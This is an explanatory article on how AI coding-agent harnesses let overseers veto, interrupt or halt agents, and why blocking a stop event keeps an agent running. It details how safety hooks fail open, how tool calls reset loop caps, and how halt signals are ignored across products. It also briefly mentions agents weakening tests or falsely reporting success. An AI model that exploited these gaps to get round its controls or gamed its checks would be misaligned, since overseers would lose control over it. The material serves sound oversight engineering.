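# When blocking an AI agent keeps it running: stop signals with opposite effects

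## How an agent runs and where an overseer can say no

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. It reads files, runs commands, takes in the results and continues until the task is done. Software that runs agents usually lets an overseer, either a person or another program, block what the agent is about to do. These controls have names such as block, deny, reject, cancel and interrupt, and they do not all have the same effect. The effect depends on when the signal arrives during the agent's run. Blocking a command stops it from running, but blocking the event "the agent is about to finish" keeps the agent working.

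### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text, but it cannot open a file. The software around it, which developers call the harness, does that. In Anthropic's *Glossary* for its coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The harness supplies file access, a way to run commands, permission checks and the loop that links one action to the next.

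Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes what happens when a programmer tells a coding agent to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model's output contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, in this case the command `npm test`. The harness runs the command and calls the model again with the result, which is three failed tests. The model's second output contains tool calls to read auth.ts and its test file. The third contains calls to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, and all three now pass. The fourth is plain text reporting that the bug is fixed. The loop ends because this output contains no tool call.

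In this design the model has no stop command. The harness treats an output without a tool call as the end of the work, shows the text to the programmer and waits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same rule in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and adds that the closing message may also be a question for the user. Strands Agents, a toolkit from Amazon Web Services, instead has an experimental stop tool that the model can call. The tool sets a flag, which the harness checks after the current batch of tool calls is complete. The harness then ends the loop without calling the model again.

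The model also keeps no memory of the job between calls. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation each time, including earlier messages, tool calls and results, with the new material at the end. An overseer's signal, such as a keypress or an exit code, therefore affects the model's next output only if the harness writes it into that text.

From here on, "turn" means the whole stretch from the programmer's request to the closing message. Bolin and Anthropic's glossary use the word this way, but Anthropic's description of the loop counts each round trip as a turn, which makes the job above four turns long. GitHub's *The agent loop* uses the word for each model call in the Copilot command-line agent. A programmer who caps the example job at two turns in Anthropic's toolkit will stop it before the edit, partway through the first turn as the glossary defines it.

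As the loop runs, it passes through events, which are named points where the harness can consult an overseer. In Claude Code, the PreToolUse event comes just before a tool runs, and the Stop event comes when the main agent has finished responding. A hook is a script, web service or model call that somebody has attached to an event in advance, and its answer can change what happens next. Anthropic calls hooks deterministic because they run at fixed points and the model does not control whether they run. The programmer in the example might attach a hook to PreToolUse that blocks any edit to the test file, so that the agent cannot make the tests pass by weakening them. The programmer might also add a stop hook, which runs when the agent is about to end its turn, to rerun the tests and keep the turn from ending while any test fails.

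An agent can hand part of its job to a subagent, such as finding every file that uses auth.ts. The subagent has its own conversation and its own loop, and only its final message returns to the main agent, as the result of a tool call. An event also occurs when the subagent tries to finish, and a hook can block it from finishing. If the hook allows it to finish, only the subagent stops, and the main agent continues with the answer.

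### Four ways to intervene

An overseer has four channels into this loop, which do not all have the same receiver: a hook's answer, a reply to a permission request, a text message and an interrupt.

A hook returns its decision to the harness. Suppose the agent's next tool call is `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a shell command that deletes a directory and its contents. In the walk-through of this case in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the harness holds the call back and passes the command to the hook script. The script finds the forbidden pattern and prints a decision, deny, along with a reason. The harness reads the decision, does not run the command, and gives the model the reason in place of a result. The harness has already refused the command before the model receives any text about it, so the block does not depend on the model's cooperation. If a hook does not block a call, the call still has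 to pass the ordinary permission checks, any of which can refuse it.

A reply to a permission request also goes to the harness, though a person usually gives it. When a tool call needs approval that no rule has granted, the harness pauses and asks. The pause can last indefinitely, according to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*. If the answer is no, the tool does not run, and the model gets a message about the refusal and may try something else. Anthropic's sample program for this step prints "Allow this action? (y/n)" and treats every reply except the letter y as a denial. Someone who types "stop" may mean the whole task, but the program refuses only that one tool call. It discards the word and sends the model the fixed message "User denied this action". Anthropic suggests that real applications also let people give feedback or change the agent's direction.

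If the programmer types "leave auth.ts alone" while the agent is working, the harness queues the message for the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that if tool calls are running, the model gets the message after they finish, within the same turn. Codex has an equivalent request, turn/steer, which OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes as adding user input to the turn in progress. No code enforces these messages. They work if the model's next outputs respect them, and any command already running finishes first.

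An interrupt goes to the running process. When the programmer presses Escape in Claude Code, the harness catches the keypress and cancels the current tool call, and the agent waits for a new instruction. If the tool call is a running program, the operating system kills it. Claude Code does not run stop hooks after a user interrupt, so the programmer's test-checking hook can't send the agent back to work. But if messages are queued when the programmer presses Escape, Claude Code sends them next and the agent starts again. An overseer can also have the operating system kill the harness itself, which ends the loop regardless of what the hooks or the model would have produced next.

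### What a veto does

Products variously use "block", "deny" and "reject" for the same operation, a veto, which is a signal by which an overseer prevents an event. A veto means only that the event does not happen. Vetoing an action, such as the edit to auth.ts, makes the agent do less than it otherwise would have, but vetoing the end of the turn makes it do more, because the loop has to run again.

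In Claude Code, the two cases can share a single signal. A hook script can block an event by exiting with code 2, which Anthropic describes as the way to signal "stop, don't do this." At PreToolUse that code blocks the tool call, but at the Stop event it prevents the agent from stopping.

Crossing the overseer's two possible answers with the two kinds of event gives four cases.

| | The event is an action | The event is a stop |
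|---|---|---|
| **The overseer allows it** | The action runs and the turn goes on | The turn ends |
| **The overseer vetoes it** | The action does not run and the turn goes on | The turn does not end and the agent does more work |

If the overseer allows an action, the agent carries it out and continues. If the overseer vetoes the action, the agent skips it and continues. If the agent tries to stop and the overseer vetoes that, the agent also continues. Of the four possible responses, only allowing a stop ends the turn.

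An overseer who vetoes a single action issues a denial. Vetoing the agent's attempt to stop is called an inverted veto because it makes the agent keep working, and the extra round of work is called a continuation.

The table also shows that the overseer can allow a stop only after the model produces an output with no tool call. Until then, neither a yes nor a no ends the turn, even if the overseer badly wants to end it. Refusing every action may end it indirectly. Anthropic says that after a denial the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, and such a report is an attempt to stop. But a stop hook can veto that attempt. If the programmer in the example starts denying edits to auth.ts while the test-checking hook is in place, the agent can neither repair the code nor finish.

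Products therefore offer a run-level halt, which ends the agent's whole run instead of deciding one event. Most Claude Code hooks can stop the agent entirely by returning `continue: false`, which overrides any other decision in the same response. The names are easy to confuse at the Stop event, where returning "block" keeps the agent running and returning `continue: false` ends the run. In Letta, another agent platform, a reply that denies a tool call can also stop the turn by including `interrupt: true`.

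Real products have exceptions to the table. In Claude Code, the PostToolBatch event occurs after a group of tool calls has finished and before the next model call, and a veto there ends the loop. This fits the rule if we treat the veto as blocking the next model call, but that is hard to guess from the event's name.

Hooks that query a language model instead of running a script differ from the table in another way. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, such a hook returns "ok" as true or false. At PreToolUse, false denies the tool call and by default also ends the turn, whereas a script that denies the same call leaves the turn running. Replacing a script with a model-based hook there, with no other changes, therefore turns a denial into something close to a halt. At Stop, false keeps the agent working unless the response also marks the condition as impossible to satisfy.

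Claude Code also limits how many times in a row an inverted veto can keep the agent running. After eight consecutive continuations with no tool call in between, it overrides the next veto and lets the turn end. An overseer can raise this limit.

### Three things a person may mean by "stop"

People who tell an agent to stop can mean different things, and they are seldom thinking about events. Suppose the programmer sees a proposed edit to auth.ts and says "stop". They may mean "not this action", because the bug is in the test file and the agent should fix it there. They may mean "not this task", perhaps because a colleague has already repaired the code and the agent should drop the job and wait. Or they may mean "nothing further at all", because the agent is damaging something and everything it has started or scheduled has to end.

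A denial fits the first meaning but does too little for the other two, because the turn continues and the agent may reach the same result by another route. An interrupt fits the second meaning if no messages are waiting in the queue. It does more than the first requires, because a programmer who only wanted a different edit must then restart the idle agent.

Stopping all of an agent's activity is the hardest, because work can outlast the turn that started it. When a turn is about to end, Claude Code gives its stop hooks a list of background tasks still in progress and a list of scheduled wake-ups. Anthropic provides these lists so that a hook can distinguish a finished session from one that is waiting for background work to wake it. In Anthropic's sample, the agent has just reported that a refactoring is complete, but a command that watches a system log is still running, and a scheduled prompt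 will have the agent check the build at 9 a.m. every weekday. If a hook allows the stop, the turn ends, but the command keeps running and the prompt stays scheduled. For Codex, OpenAI lists one request that cancels the turn in progress and a separate, still experimental one that stops the background terminals.

Pressing Escape sends the same signal whichever of the three the programmer means, and so does typing n at a permission prompt. The programmer can explain which one they mean in a message or in the reason given with a denial. The harness passes either to the model as text, and what happens next depends on how the model interprets it.

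## How blocking a stop event keeps an agent working

The stop hook in the auth.ts example, which reruns the tests before the agent may finish, takes only a few lines of shell script.

### A stop hook, step by step

Suppose the model has edited auth.ts and writes a closing message that the bug is fixed. Before handing control back, the harness raises the Stop event and runs the hook script. According to Anthropic, the script's input includes the text of the closing message, the location of the conversation's log file and a field named `stop_hook_active`. The field is false on this first run.

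The script runs `npm test`, and two tests fail. The script writes "Two tests in auth.test.ts still fail" to its error output and exits with code 2. In response to that code, the harness keeps the turn open and calls the model again, giving it the script's message as the reason to continue. The model then makes a call to read the failing tests, and the loop runs as before. When the model next tries to finish, the Stop event occurs again, now with `stop_hook_active` set to true. This time the tests pass, the script exits with code 0, and the turn ends.

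The script could also have sent the veto as structured output, by exiting with code 0 and printing `"decision": "block"` with a reason. The reason is required and reaches the model the same way as the error message. The decision field accepts only `"block"`, so a hook lets the agent stop by leaving the field out or printing nothing.

A hook can also keep the agent working without blocking anything. If it returns an `additionalContext` field with text such as "Please run the test suite before finishing", the conversation continues so the model can act on it. Anthropic recommends this for routine guidance because the transcript then shows "Stop hook feedback" instead of a hook error. At PreToolUse or PostToolUse, the same field only places a note next to the tool's result, but using it to leave a note at the end of a turn starts another round of work.

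When a hook blocks a stop, the harness can force another model call, but it can't make the model do anything useful with it. If the model responds to the hook's reason for blocking with more text and no tool call, the harness treats that as a new attempt to stop and runs the hook again.

Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* warns that stop hooks run whenever Claude finishes responding, even if the task is incomplete. For example, if the agent stops to ask the programmer which of two password rules is correct, the tests are probably still failing, and the test-checking hook will send the agent back to work before the programmer has answered.

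### What exit code 2 does at each event

Anthropic describes exit code 2 as meaning "stop, don't do this". A table directly below that description lists what the code does at each of 33 events, and the entry for Stop is "Prevents Claude from stopping, continues the conversation". Anthropic explains that the effect depends on the event, because a hook can still block some events while others have already happened. This explanation doesn't distinguish blocks that make an agent do less from blocks that make it do more.

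Anthropic's table goes event by event. Sorting the same entries by effect gives this:

| Effect of exit code 2 | Number of events | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses one step | 11 | PreToolUse (a tool call), UserPromptSubmit (a prompt), UserPromptExpansion (a typed command), TaskCreated (a new task), ConfigChange (a settings change), PreCompact (condensing the conversation), PreModelSwitch (a change of model), Elicitation and ElicitationResult (a tool server's request for user input, and the reply), WorktreeCreate and WorktreeRemove (making or deleting a separate working copy) |
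| Keeps an agent working | 3 | Stop, SubagentStop, TeammateIdle |
| Keeps a task open | 1 | TaskCompleted |
| Ends the loop | 1 | PostToolBatch |
| Gives the model a message but prevents nothing | 2 | PostToolUse, PostToolUseFailure |
| Has no effect on the run | 15 | PermissionRequest, PermissionDenied, StopFailure, SessionStart, SessionEnd, SubagentStart and nine others |

Most vetoes in the first row restrain the agent. A veto at UserPromptSubmit can keep an idle agent idle, because a blocked prompt never reaches the model. Hooks on that event run when a person types something, when a scheduled prompt comes due, or when a background subagent reports back.

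SubagentStop works like Stop, except that the subagent receives the hook's message as its next instruction. The event also occurs when some of Claude Code's internal helpers finish, such as those that suggest prompts or answer side questions. A hook written to check research subagents will also run for these helpers if it doesn't filter by agent type.

The TeammateIdle event occurs when a teammate, one of several agents working as a team, is about to go idle. The effect of blocking it depends on the type of hook. If a script exits with code 2, the teammate continues working. If a hook that queries a language model returns `"ok": false`, the teammate stops, unless `continueOnBlock` is set in the hook's configuration. If an experimental hook that starts a subagent to inspect the files before deciding returns `"ok": false`, the teammate continues working. By default, replacing a script with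 a model query therefore reverses the effect of a failed check.

Blocking a TaskCompleted event prevents the agent from marking an entry in its task list as complete, and the model receives the reason. This is narrower than preventing the agent from stopping, though the two often serve the same purpose. Anthropic's sample TaskCompleted script runs the test suite and exits with code 2 if any test fails.

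PostToolBatch is the only event where exit code 2 ends work already under way. At PermissionRequest, which occurs when a tool call needs a permission decision, the harness ignores exit code 2, discards the script's message and continues the permission process as if the hook had not answered. This event is the most likely to mislead someone who wants to refuse an action. To refuse, the script has to return a structured decision whose behavior is "deny".

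### Why developers block stops on purpose

Developers block stop events because models sometimes finish too early. A model can write a confident closing message while the tests still fail, and it may skip a written instruction to run them first. Mensch, in *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem*, describes a team at OneOnMe that replaced such written rules with scripts for the steps its coding agent kept skipping. The agent could not end its turn until it had finished the review or fixed the formatting error the script checked for.

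The usual example is a rule that tests must pass. In Anthropic's version, a subagent runs the unit tests before the main agent may stop, with a time limit of 120 seconds. For teams of agents, an Anthropic sample script keeps a teammate from going idle until a particular build file exists. In both cases the developer wants the agent to keep working, so a block is the right tool.

Claude Code also has a command for this, `/goal`. A programmer types a condition, such as that all tests in a directory pass, and the agent starts working toward it immediately. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the command is a wrapper around a stop hook that lasts for one session. Each time the agent finishes, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts. "Not yet met" sends the agent back to work with the verdict's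 reason as guidance. "Met" and "impossible" both clear the goal, but the harness records an impossible goal as failed.

This takes the decision to stop away from the model that does the work. *Loop engineering* (Anthropic, 2026), a guide to running agents in repeated cycles, argues that the working model then no longer has to judge what is "good enough" and end the loop early. In the guide's example, the goal is a score of at least 90 from Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, with the added instruction "stop after 5 tries".

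The evaluating model runs no commands and reads no files, though, so it judges only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises writing conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. An agent's false report of success is less likely to get past a script that runs the tests, but the script can't detect an impossible condition unless its author anticipated it.

A programmer can also combine a goal with auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code approves tool calls without asking a person. Anthropic says `/goal` removes the prompts for each turn, so with both switched on, the agent can work unattended for as long as the evaluating model keeps returning "not yet met". If a programmer starts a goal from a script with the default settings, nothing appears on the screen until the run ends, and Anthropic notes that a long run can look stuck.

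An agent with a goal can also start working again while it is idle. If background work is still running at the end of a round, the harness postpones the evaluation. After 30 minutes, it can start a new round that prompts the agent to check on the background tasks. The next check-in comes an hour later, and any after that come every two hours. The harness starts at most three check-ins from idle before it waits for a person to type something.

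To remove a goal early in Claude Code, the programmer can type `/goal clear`, `/goal stop` or `/goal cancel`. Here "stop" withdraws the instruction to keep working. Anthropic also uses "stop" to explain exit code 2, which can keep the agent working.

Other developers build such loops by hand or find them in other products. *Deep Dive into Claude Code Hooks*, from James' Growth Diary, lists the "Ralph Loop" among the practical uses of stop hooks. This loop gives the agent the same prompt again each time it tries to finish. Codex has its own `/goal` command. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends it for code migrations, large refactorings and repeated deployment attempts, where the agent should work toward a stopping condition that it can verify.

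### Whether "block" has one meaning

There is a good case that Claude Code uses "block" consistently, always to mean that the named event does not happen, whether that event is a tool call or a stop. People choose the event when they install a hook, so they know what it will prevent. Someone who attaches a test script to the Stop event wants a block to keep the agent from finishing yet.

If the rule were based on outcomes and exit code 2 meant "make the agent do less", then at Stop it would have to let the agent stop. Exit code 0 already does that, so a hook would need a third signal to send the agent back to work. The event-based rule also lets the test script from the example work unchanged at Stop, SubagentStop and TaskCompleted.

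The objection to the event-based rule is that overseers usually think about outcomes. A person who blocks an agent in an emergency wants to know whether the agent will now do more or less, and they can't tell from the rule.

A team might write an emergency script that exits with code 2 and the message "Halted by operator" whenever a file named HALT exists in the project folder, and attach it to both PreToolUse and Stop. When the agent starts deleting the wrong records, somebody creates the file, and the harness refuses the next tool call, as intended. The model then responds that it cannot proceed, which the harness treats as an attempt to stop, so it runs the script again. The script finds the file and exits with code 2, and the harness calls the model again with "Halted by operator" as the reason to continue.

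The agent now can't act or finish. The team mistakenly took Anthropic's description literally and used the signal for "stop" at the Stop event. It would have done better to attach the script only to PreToolUse, because the turn would then have ended when the model gave up.

Claude Code does not follow the event-based rule everywhere, either. A PostToolUse hook can return `"decision": "block"`, but the tool has already run. According to Anthropic, the decision only adds the hook's reason next to the tool's result. At TeammateIdle, a negative answer from a model-based hook should keep the teammate working under the rule, but by default it lets the teammate stop.

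In at least one Claude Code setting, Anthropic distinguishes events by what happens when they are blocked. The setting makes a broken hook block its event, except at Stop, SubagentStop, TaskCompleted and TeammateIdle. Anthropic's stated reason is that exit code 2 at these four events sends the agent back to work, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run.

The consistency argument holds for a developer who writes one script for one event. It fails for people who don't know which event the signal belongs to, such as a colleague who reuses the script elsewhere or an operator who sees only the word "blocked" in a log. Much of the confusion comes from the word "stop" in Anthropic's gloss. "Don't do this" fits nearly every event that a hook can block, but "stop", read as an instruction to the agent, fits only PostToolBatch.

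### The flag and the cap

A stop hook that blocks every attempt to stop could keep an agent running indefinitely. Claude Code has two guards against this, one that the hook's author has to use and one that the harness applies automatically.

A hook script can avoid an endless loop by checking the `stop_hook_active` field, which is true when the agent is already continuing because of a stop hook. Anthropic recommends that the script read this field first and exit with code 0 if it is true, so that it blocks one stop and allows the next. But the check is then only a single reminder, because the script lets the agent stop on its second attempt even if the tests are still failing. Anthropic mentions that the script could instead read the conversation log to work out whether its condition can still be met, but such a script is harder to write.

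The harness caps consecutive continuations at eight and prints a warning when it ends a turn because of the cap. The cap also covers hooks that return `additionalContext` instead of a block. A developer whose hook needs more attempts can raise the cap with the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_STOP_HOOK_BLOCK_CAP`.

The count resets to zero every time the agent calls a tool. Without the reset, a limit of eight rounds could cut an agent off in the middle of useful work, such as repairing a difficult set of tests, which may need thirty rounds. Anthropic's account of `/goal` describes several rounds without tool use as a lack of progress. But tool use is a poor measure of progress, because listing the contents of a folder resets the count just as fixing a bug does.

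For example, a hook might require a file named release.sig, which only a signing server can create. The agent has no access to that server, so the file can never exist. The hook ignores `stop_hook_active` and returns a block with the reason "release.sig is missing". For illustration, each model call takes 20 seconds and costs $0.05, and tools and hooks take no time.

In the first case, the agent answers every veto with text alone, explaining that it can't create the file, and tries to stop again. The hook's first eight vetoes each make the agent continue, and the harness overrides the ninth. The eight extra model calls take 2 minutes and 40 seconds and cost $0.40.

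In the second case, the agent looks in the folder each time before reporting that the file is still missing. Each round now takes two model calls, one that requests the folder listing and one that produces the closing message. The count rises to one when a continuation begins and returns to zero when the agent lists the folder, so it never reaches two. At 40 seconds a round, the agent completes 90 rounds an hour. If nobody intervenes for eight hours, it makes 1,440 extra model calls, costing $72. The real cost would probably be higher, because the conversation grows with each round and the model reprocesses it on every call.

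One tool call in every eighth continuation is enough to reset the count before the harness can override a veto.

| Does the hook check the flag? | What the agent does | Highest count | Continuations | Extra model calls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Answers with text only | 8 | 8 | 8 | The harness ends the turn at the ninth veto |
| No | Uses one tool in every round | 1 | 720 | 1,440 | Still running after eight hours |
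| No | Uses one tool in every eighth round | 8 | 1,280 | 1,440 | Still running after eight hours |
| Yes | Uses one tool in every round | 1 | 1 | 2 | The hook allows the second attempt to stop |

The wording of the hook's error message also matters. Anthropic notes that if a stop hook exits with code 2, prints nothing to standard output and has an error message such as "No such file or directory", the harness treats the script as missing and lets the agent stop. A developer who tested the release.sig hook in that form could conclude that it was harmless, then create the endless loop by writing a clearer message.

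Under `/goal`, a run with the same condition might end sooner, because the evaluating model can return "impossible" once the conversation shows that the agent has no access to the signing server. A programmer can also write a limit into the condition, such as "stop after 5 tries", which Anthropic presents as a maximum number of turns. This limit depends on both models counting correctly because, according to Anthropic's documentation of the command, the agent reports its progress against the limit and the evaluating model judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached it.

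When the harness cuts a loop short, it doesn't remove what caused the loop. With `/goal`, it returns control to the programmer but keeps the goal, and evaluation resumes after the next prompt. An ordinary stop hook also stays installed, so the release.sig hook will block the end of the next turn too.

### How the guards changed

Version 2.1.147 of Claude Code introduced the cap. Mensch quotes the entry from its release notes: "Fixed stop hooks that block repeatedly looping forever".

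Mensch's team had run into the problem before the release. Some of its hooks had bugs, and others checked a file while the agent was still writing it. A hook could also reject a bypass file, which was meant to let the agent past a check, because another file had a later timestamp. In each case the hook kept blocking and the agent kept retrying until somebody noticed. That was tolerable when a person was watching, but not for unattended overnight jobs or six agents running in parallel. The team had written three recovery rules for the agent, including one to touch the bypass file again before retrying.

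Mensch's conclusion that the cap always lets the agent end its turn, even when a hook is faulty, is too optimistic under the rule that Anthropic now documents. Touching a file normally takes a tool call, which resets the count. An agent that followed the team's recovery rule before every retry would never reach the cap, so the rule could disable the guard that was supposed to replace it. Mensch also advises developers whose hooks reach eight consecutive blocks to look for the fault in the setup before raising the limit, and this advice holds up better.

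Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, had a fault in the other guard. Its equivalent of the Stop event is AfterAgent, and hooks on that event also receive a `stop_hook_active` field. Aarchi-07 (2026), in *fix(hooks): propagate stopHookActive in AfterAgent retry path*, found that Gemini CLI never set the field to true when it retried after a veto. Even a hook that followed the recommended practice and checked the field would always find it false, treat each retry as the first attempt to stop, and block again, which could cause an endless loop.

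Aarchi-07 opened the repair as pull request 20439 on February 26, 2026. The code had a second fault. A counter meant to keep the hook from running more than once per prompt prevented it from running at all on some retries. The first version of the repair lowered the counter manually, but an automated reviewer and a project maintainer both pointed out that the program would then lower it twice. This could have stopped AfterAgent hooks from running in later turns, along with any safety checks they performed. The final version left the counter alone and let the hook run on any retry where the field was true.

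The corrected code then failed one of the project's own tests. The harness was setting `stop_hook_active` correctly by then, but the test's hook never read its input and always returned "block". Because the hook now ran on every retry, it kept blocking until the test ran out of prepared model replies and the program crashed. Aarchi-07 rewrote the hook to allow the stop when `stop_hook_active` was true, and the project merged the change on March 6. OpenAI also changed how Codex handles repeated blocks that month, in pull request 14532.

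## Hook failures and differences between products

A hook is a program, so it can crash, time out or go missing. When that happens, most harnesses let the event go ahead, which engineers call failing open. The opposite, failing closed, prevents the event.

A hook failure, like a veto, affects the agent differently depending on the event. If a hook that guards tool calls crashes and fails open, the agent may take an action the hook would have refused. If the test-checking stop hook crashes and fails open, the agent stops without the tests being checked.

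### When a hook fails in Claude Code

A Claude Code hook script signals its decision by exiting with code 0 or 2. Any other code normally counts as an error that blocks nothing, unless the script also printed a valid decision. Anthropic warns that this includes exit code 1, even though Unix programs conventionally use 1 to report failure. Most test runners follow that convention, so if a programmer registers `npm test` directly as the stop hook, the agent will usually stop even when tests fail.

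A mistyped path to the policy script has the same result. The shell can't find the script and exits with a code like 127, and every tool call that the script should have checked goes ahead. The transcript shows a hook error notice, which Anthropic advises watching for the first time a policy hook runs, but in an unattended run there may be nobody to read it.

Slow hooks also fail open. On most events, a script has ten minutes by default before the harness cancels it and discards its output. A tool call that was waiting for the script then continues to the ordinary permission checks, which may still refuse it or ask a person. Those checks offer less protection if the programmer has approved most actions in advance.

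A few cases fail closed by default. If a PreModelSwitch hook times out, the harness blocks the model change, but if the hook crashes, the change goes through. In programs built on Anthropic's toolkit, a PreToolUse callback that times out blocks the tool call.

Installing Git for Windows can change what happens when a hook script crashes. On Windows, Claude Code normally runs hook scripts through Git Bash, a shell that comes with Git for Windows. Without Git Bash, a script that crashes at PreToolUse can block the tool call. After it is installed, the same crash lets the call through unless the hook's configuration specifies what a failure should do.

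### Making a failed hook block its event

That setting is `onFailure`, which Anthropic added in version 2.1.295 for hooks that run a script or call a web service. With `"onFailure": "block"`, a failure has the same effect as exit code 2 would at the same event. The one exception is PermissionRequest, where the harness ignores exit code 2 but denies the request if the hook fails.

Failures include a script that won't start, an exit code other than 0 or 2, a failed web request, a timeout and malformed output. A script that exits with code 1 counts as failed even if it prints "allow". Without the setting, the harness would usually ignore the exit code and apply the printed "allow".

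| Event | A hook crashes, default setting | A hook crashes, `"onFailure": "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| PreToolUse | The call goes on to the permission checks | The harness blocks the call |
| PermissionRequest | The permission process continues | The harness denies the request |
| UserPromptSubmit | The prompt reaches the model | The harness blocks the prompt |
| PostToolBatch | The loop continues | The loop ends |
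| Stop, SubagentStop, TeammateIdle | The agent stops or goes idle | No change |
| TaskCompleted | The task counts as complete | No change |
| WorktreeCreate | The harness doesn't create the working copy | No change, because it already fails closed |

Anthropic exempts the four events where a block sends the agent back to work, because the agent can't repair a broken hook. Suppose the path to the test-checking script contains a typo. If the setting applied at Stop, the agent would finish its closing message and get an error about a missing file. It would investigate, report that it couldn't help and try to stop, and the hook would fail again. Each investigation would involve a tool call, which resets the count of continuations, so the typo could keep the agent running indefinitely.

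Anthropic's explanation doesn't always hold. An agent with permission to write files could sometimes create the missing script, though it would then be writing the script that checks its own work.

The exception is a problem for developers who use stop hooks to enforce quality, because a broken check lets unfinished work through. They can make the hook fail closed by registering a command such as `./run-checks.sh || exit 2`, which blocks the agent from stopping whenever the script fails. This brings back the risk of a loop. It also doesn't cover a missing script, because the harness lets the agent stop when the error message indicates that a file doesn't exist.

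Hooks in Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating faults in cloud systems, have a similar switch called `failMode`, which defaults to "allow". Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* recommends "block" for security checks, because under the default "a hook crash silently removes the guardrail". It recommends "allow" for logging and other nonessential hooks, and its sample stop hook also uses "allow".

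In Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, hook failures produce only warnings unless the developer sets `strict = true`. With that setting, a hook failure before a tool call denies the call, and one before or after a model call ends the turn. Mistral's list of events that accept the setting includes tool calls, model calls and incoming messages, but not the agent's attempts to stop.

### Ending the run with "continue": false

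An overseer who wants to end the whole run needs a response that has the same effect at every event. In Claude Code, the closest option is the run-level halt described earlier, `"continue": false`, which overrides any decision about the event itself. The user sees the text in the accompanying `stopReason` field. That text also stays in the conversation, so the model receives it if the user resumes.

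The `continue` field would have fixed the HALT script from the previous section, which exited with code 2 and so blocked both the agent's actions and its attempt to stop. If the script had exited with code 0 and printed `"continue": false`, it would have ended the run the first time the agent tried to act or stop.

Many other events ignore the field, however. By Anthropic's event-by-event descriptions, 18 of the 33 events always discard it, and TaskCompleted sometimes does.

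| Events that ignore `"continue": false` | What happens instead |
|---|---|
| TaskCreated | The agent keeps working |
| TaskCompleted, if the agent marked the task complete with a tool | The agent keeps working |
| ConfigChange, FileChanged, CwdChanged, DirectoryAdded, InstructionsLoaded | The agent keeps working after a change of settings, file or folder, or after loading instructions |
| PreCompact, PostCompact | The harness condenses the conversation as usual |
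| Elicitation, ElicitationResult | The tool server's request for user input proceeds |
| WorktreeCreate, WorktreeRemove | The harness creates or removes the separate working copy |
| PermissionDenied, Notification, MessageDisplay | The denial, notification or message stands, and the run continues |
| Setup, SessionEnd, StopFailure | There is no turn in progress to end |

A TaskCreated hook cannot end the run. Its veto deletes the new task and sends the agent an error message, and `"continue": false` has no effect. At TaskCompleted, the effect of `"continue": false` depends on what triggered the event. The field stops a teammate that finished its turn with tasks still open, but the harness ignores it if the trigger was an agent marking the task complete.

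This mistake is most tempting with FileChanged, which fires as soon as a watched file appears or changes, whatever made the change, and so looks ideal for an emergency switch. A team could watch for the HALT file and return `"continue": false` with the on-screen message "Halted by operator". In an interactive session, the harness would show the message as a brief notification but discard the field, so the operator would see confirmation of a halt while the agent kept running.

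The field also has no effect if the developer has set the hook to run in the background, because the action it might have controlled is over by the time the hook returns its output.

### The same answers in four products

Developers reuse hook scripts across products, and some makers encourage it. *Hooks*, the documentation for the open-source coding agent OpenHands, says that its hooks are compatible with Claude Code's format and that the same scripts work in both. Codex and Gemini CLI supply some of the environment variables that scripts written for Claude Code use. A script written for one product can therefore run without errors in another but have a different effect.

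The table compares four products as their makers described them in 2026: OpenAI in May, Google in August, and Anthropic and Microsoft in November.

| Overseer's answer | Claude Code | OpenAI Codex | Gemini CLI | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of a tool call | The call does not run | The call does not run | The call does not run | The call does not run |
| Veto of a stop | The agent keeps working | The agent keeps working | The agent tries again | The agent keeps working |
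| `"continue": false` before a tool call | The run ends | The hook counts as failed and the call goes ahead | The agent loop ends | No such field documented |
| `"continue": false` at a stop | The run ends | It outranks other hooks' vetoes, and the agent stops | The session stops without a retry | No such field documented |
| Veto of a stop with no reason | A reason is required | No rule documented | A reason is required | The agent keeps working and receives a placeholder |
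| Hook crashes | The event normally goes ahead | No general rule documented | The event goes ahead with a warning | `failMode` decides, and the default is to allow |

The four products agree on the first two rows. In all of them, a script that exits with code 2 blocks a tool call, but at a stop it keeps the agent working. Microsoft explains next to its sample that a rejection at Stop "does not end the run". OpenAI's *Hooks* states that a block at Stop doesn't reject the turn but creates a new prompt that acts as if a user had typed it.

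The products disagree most about `"continue": false`, the field meant to end a run.

### One script before a tool call

Suppose a team wants to end the run whenever the agent tries to change the production database. The team writes a PreToolUse script that looks for the database's name in each command. When the script finds the name, it exits with code 0 and prints `{"continue": false, "stopReason": "Production database"}`. The agent then tries to run a command that deletes the user sessions table.

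In Claude Code, the harness runs the script before the command, reads the field, and stops the agent entirely. The programmer sees "Production database" and decides what to do next.

The team then installs the same script in Codex, which also has a PreToolUse event and passes the command to the script. The script finds the name and prints the same output. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, Codex recognizes the field but doesn't support it for this event. It marks the hook run as failed, reports an error and continues the tool call. Unless another control, such as Codex's own approval prompt, intervenes, the command deletes the table, and the model receives the result and continues.

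The script detected the danger correctly in both products. In Codex, though, its answer produced an error report and otherwise had the same effect as printing nothing.

Moving the script to PostToolUse, the event after a tool call, wouldn't end the Codex run either. Codex does support `"continue": false` there, but it replaces the tool's result with the hook's text and lets the model continue. The difference between the products is reversed when a hook returns `"continue": false` just before the harness condenses the conversation, because Codex then stops and Claude Code ignores the field.

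Other products handle the field differently. According to the hooks reference for the coding agent Command Code, the tool call runs and the session halts after the current batch. The table would already be gone when the agent stopped. Snowflake, a data-platform company, says in its agent documentation that the field stops processing "for the current hook site or turn", which could mean that it ends the turn or only the hook processing at that point.

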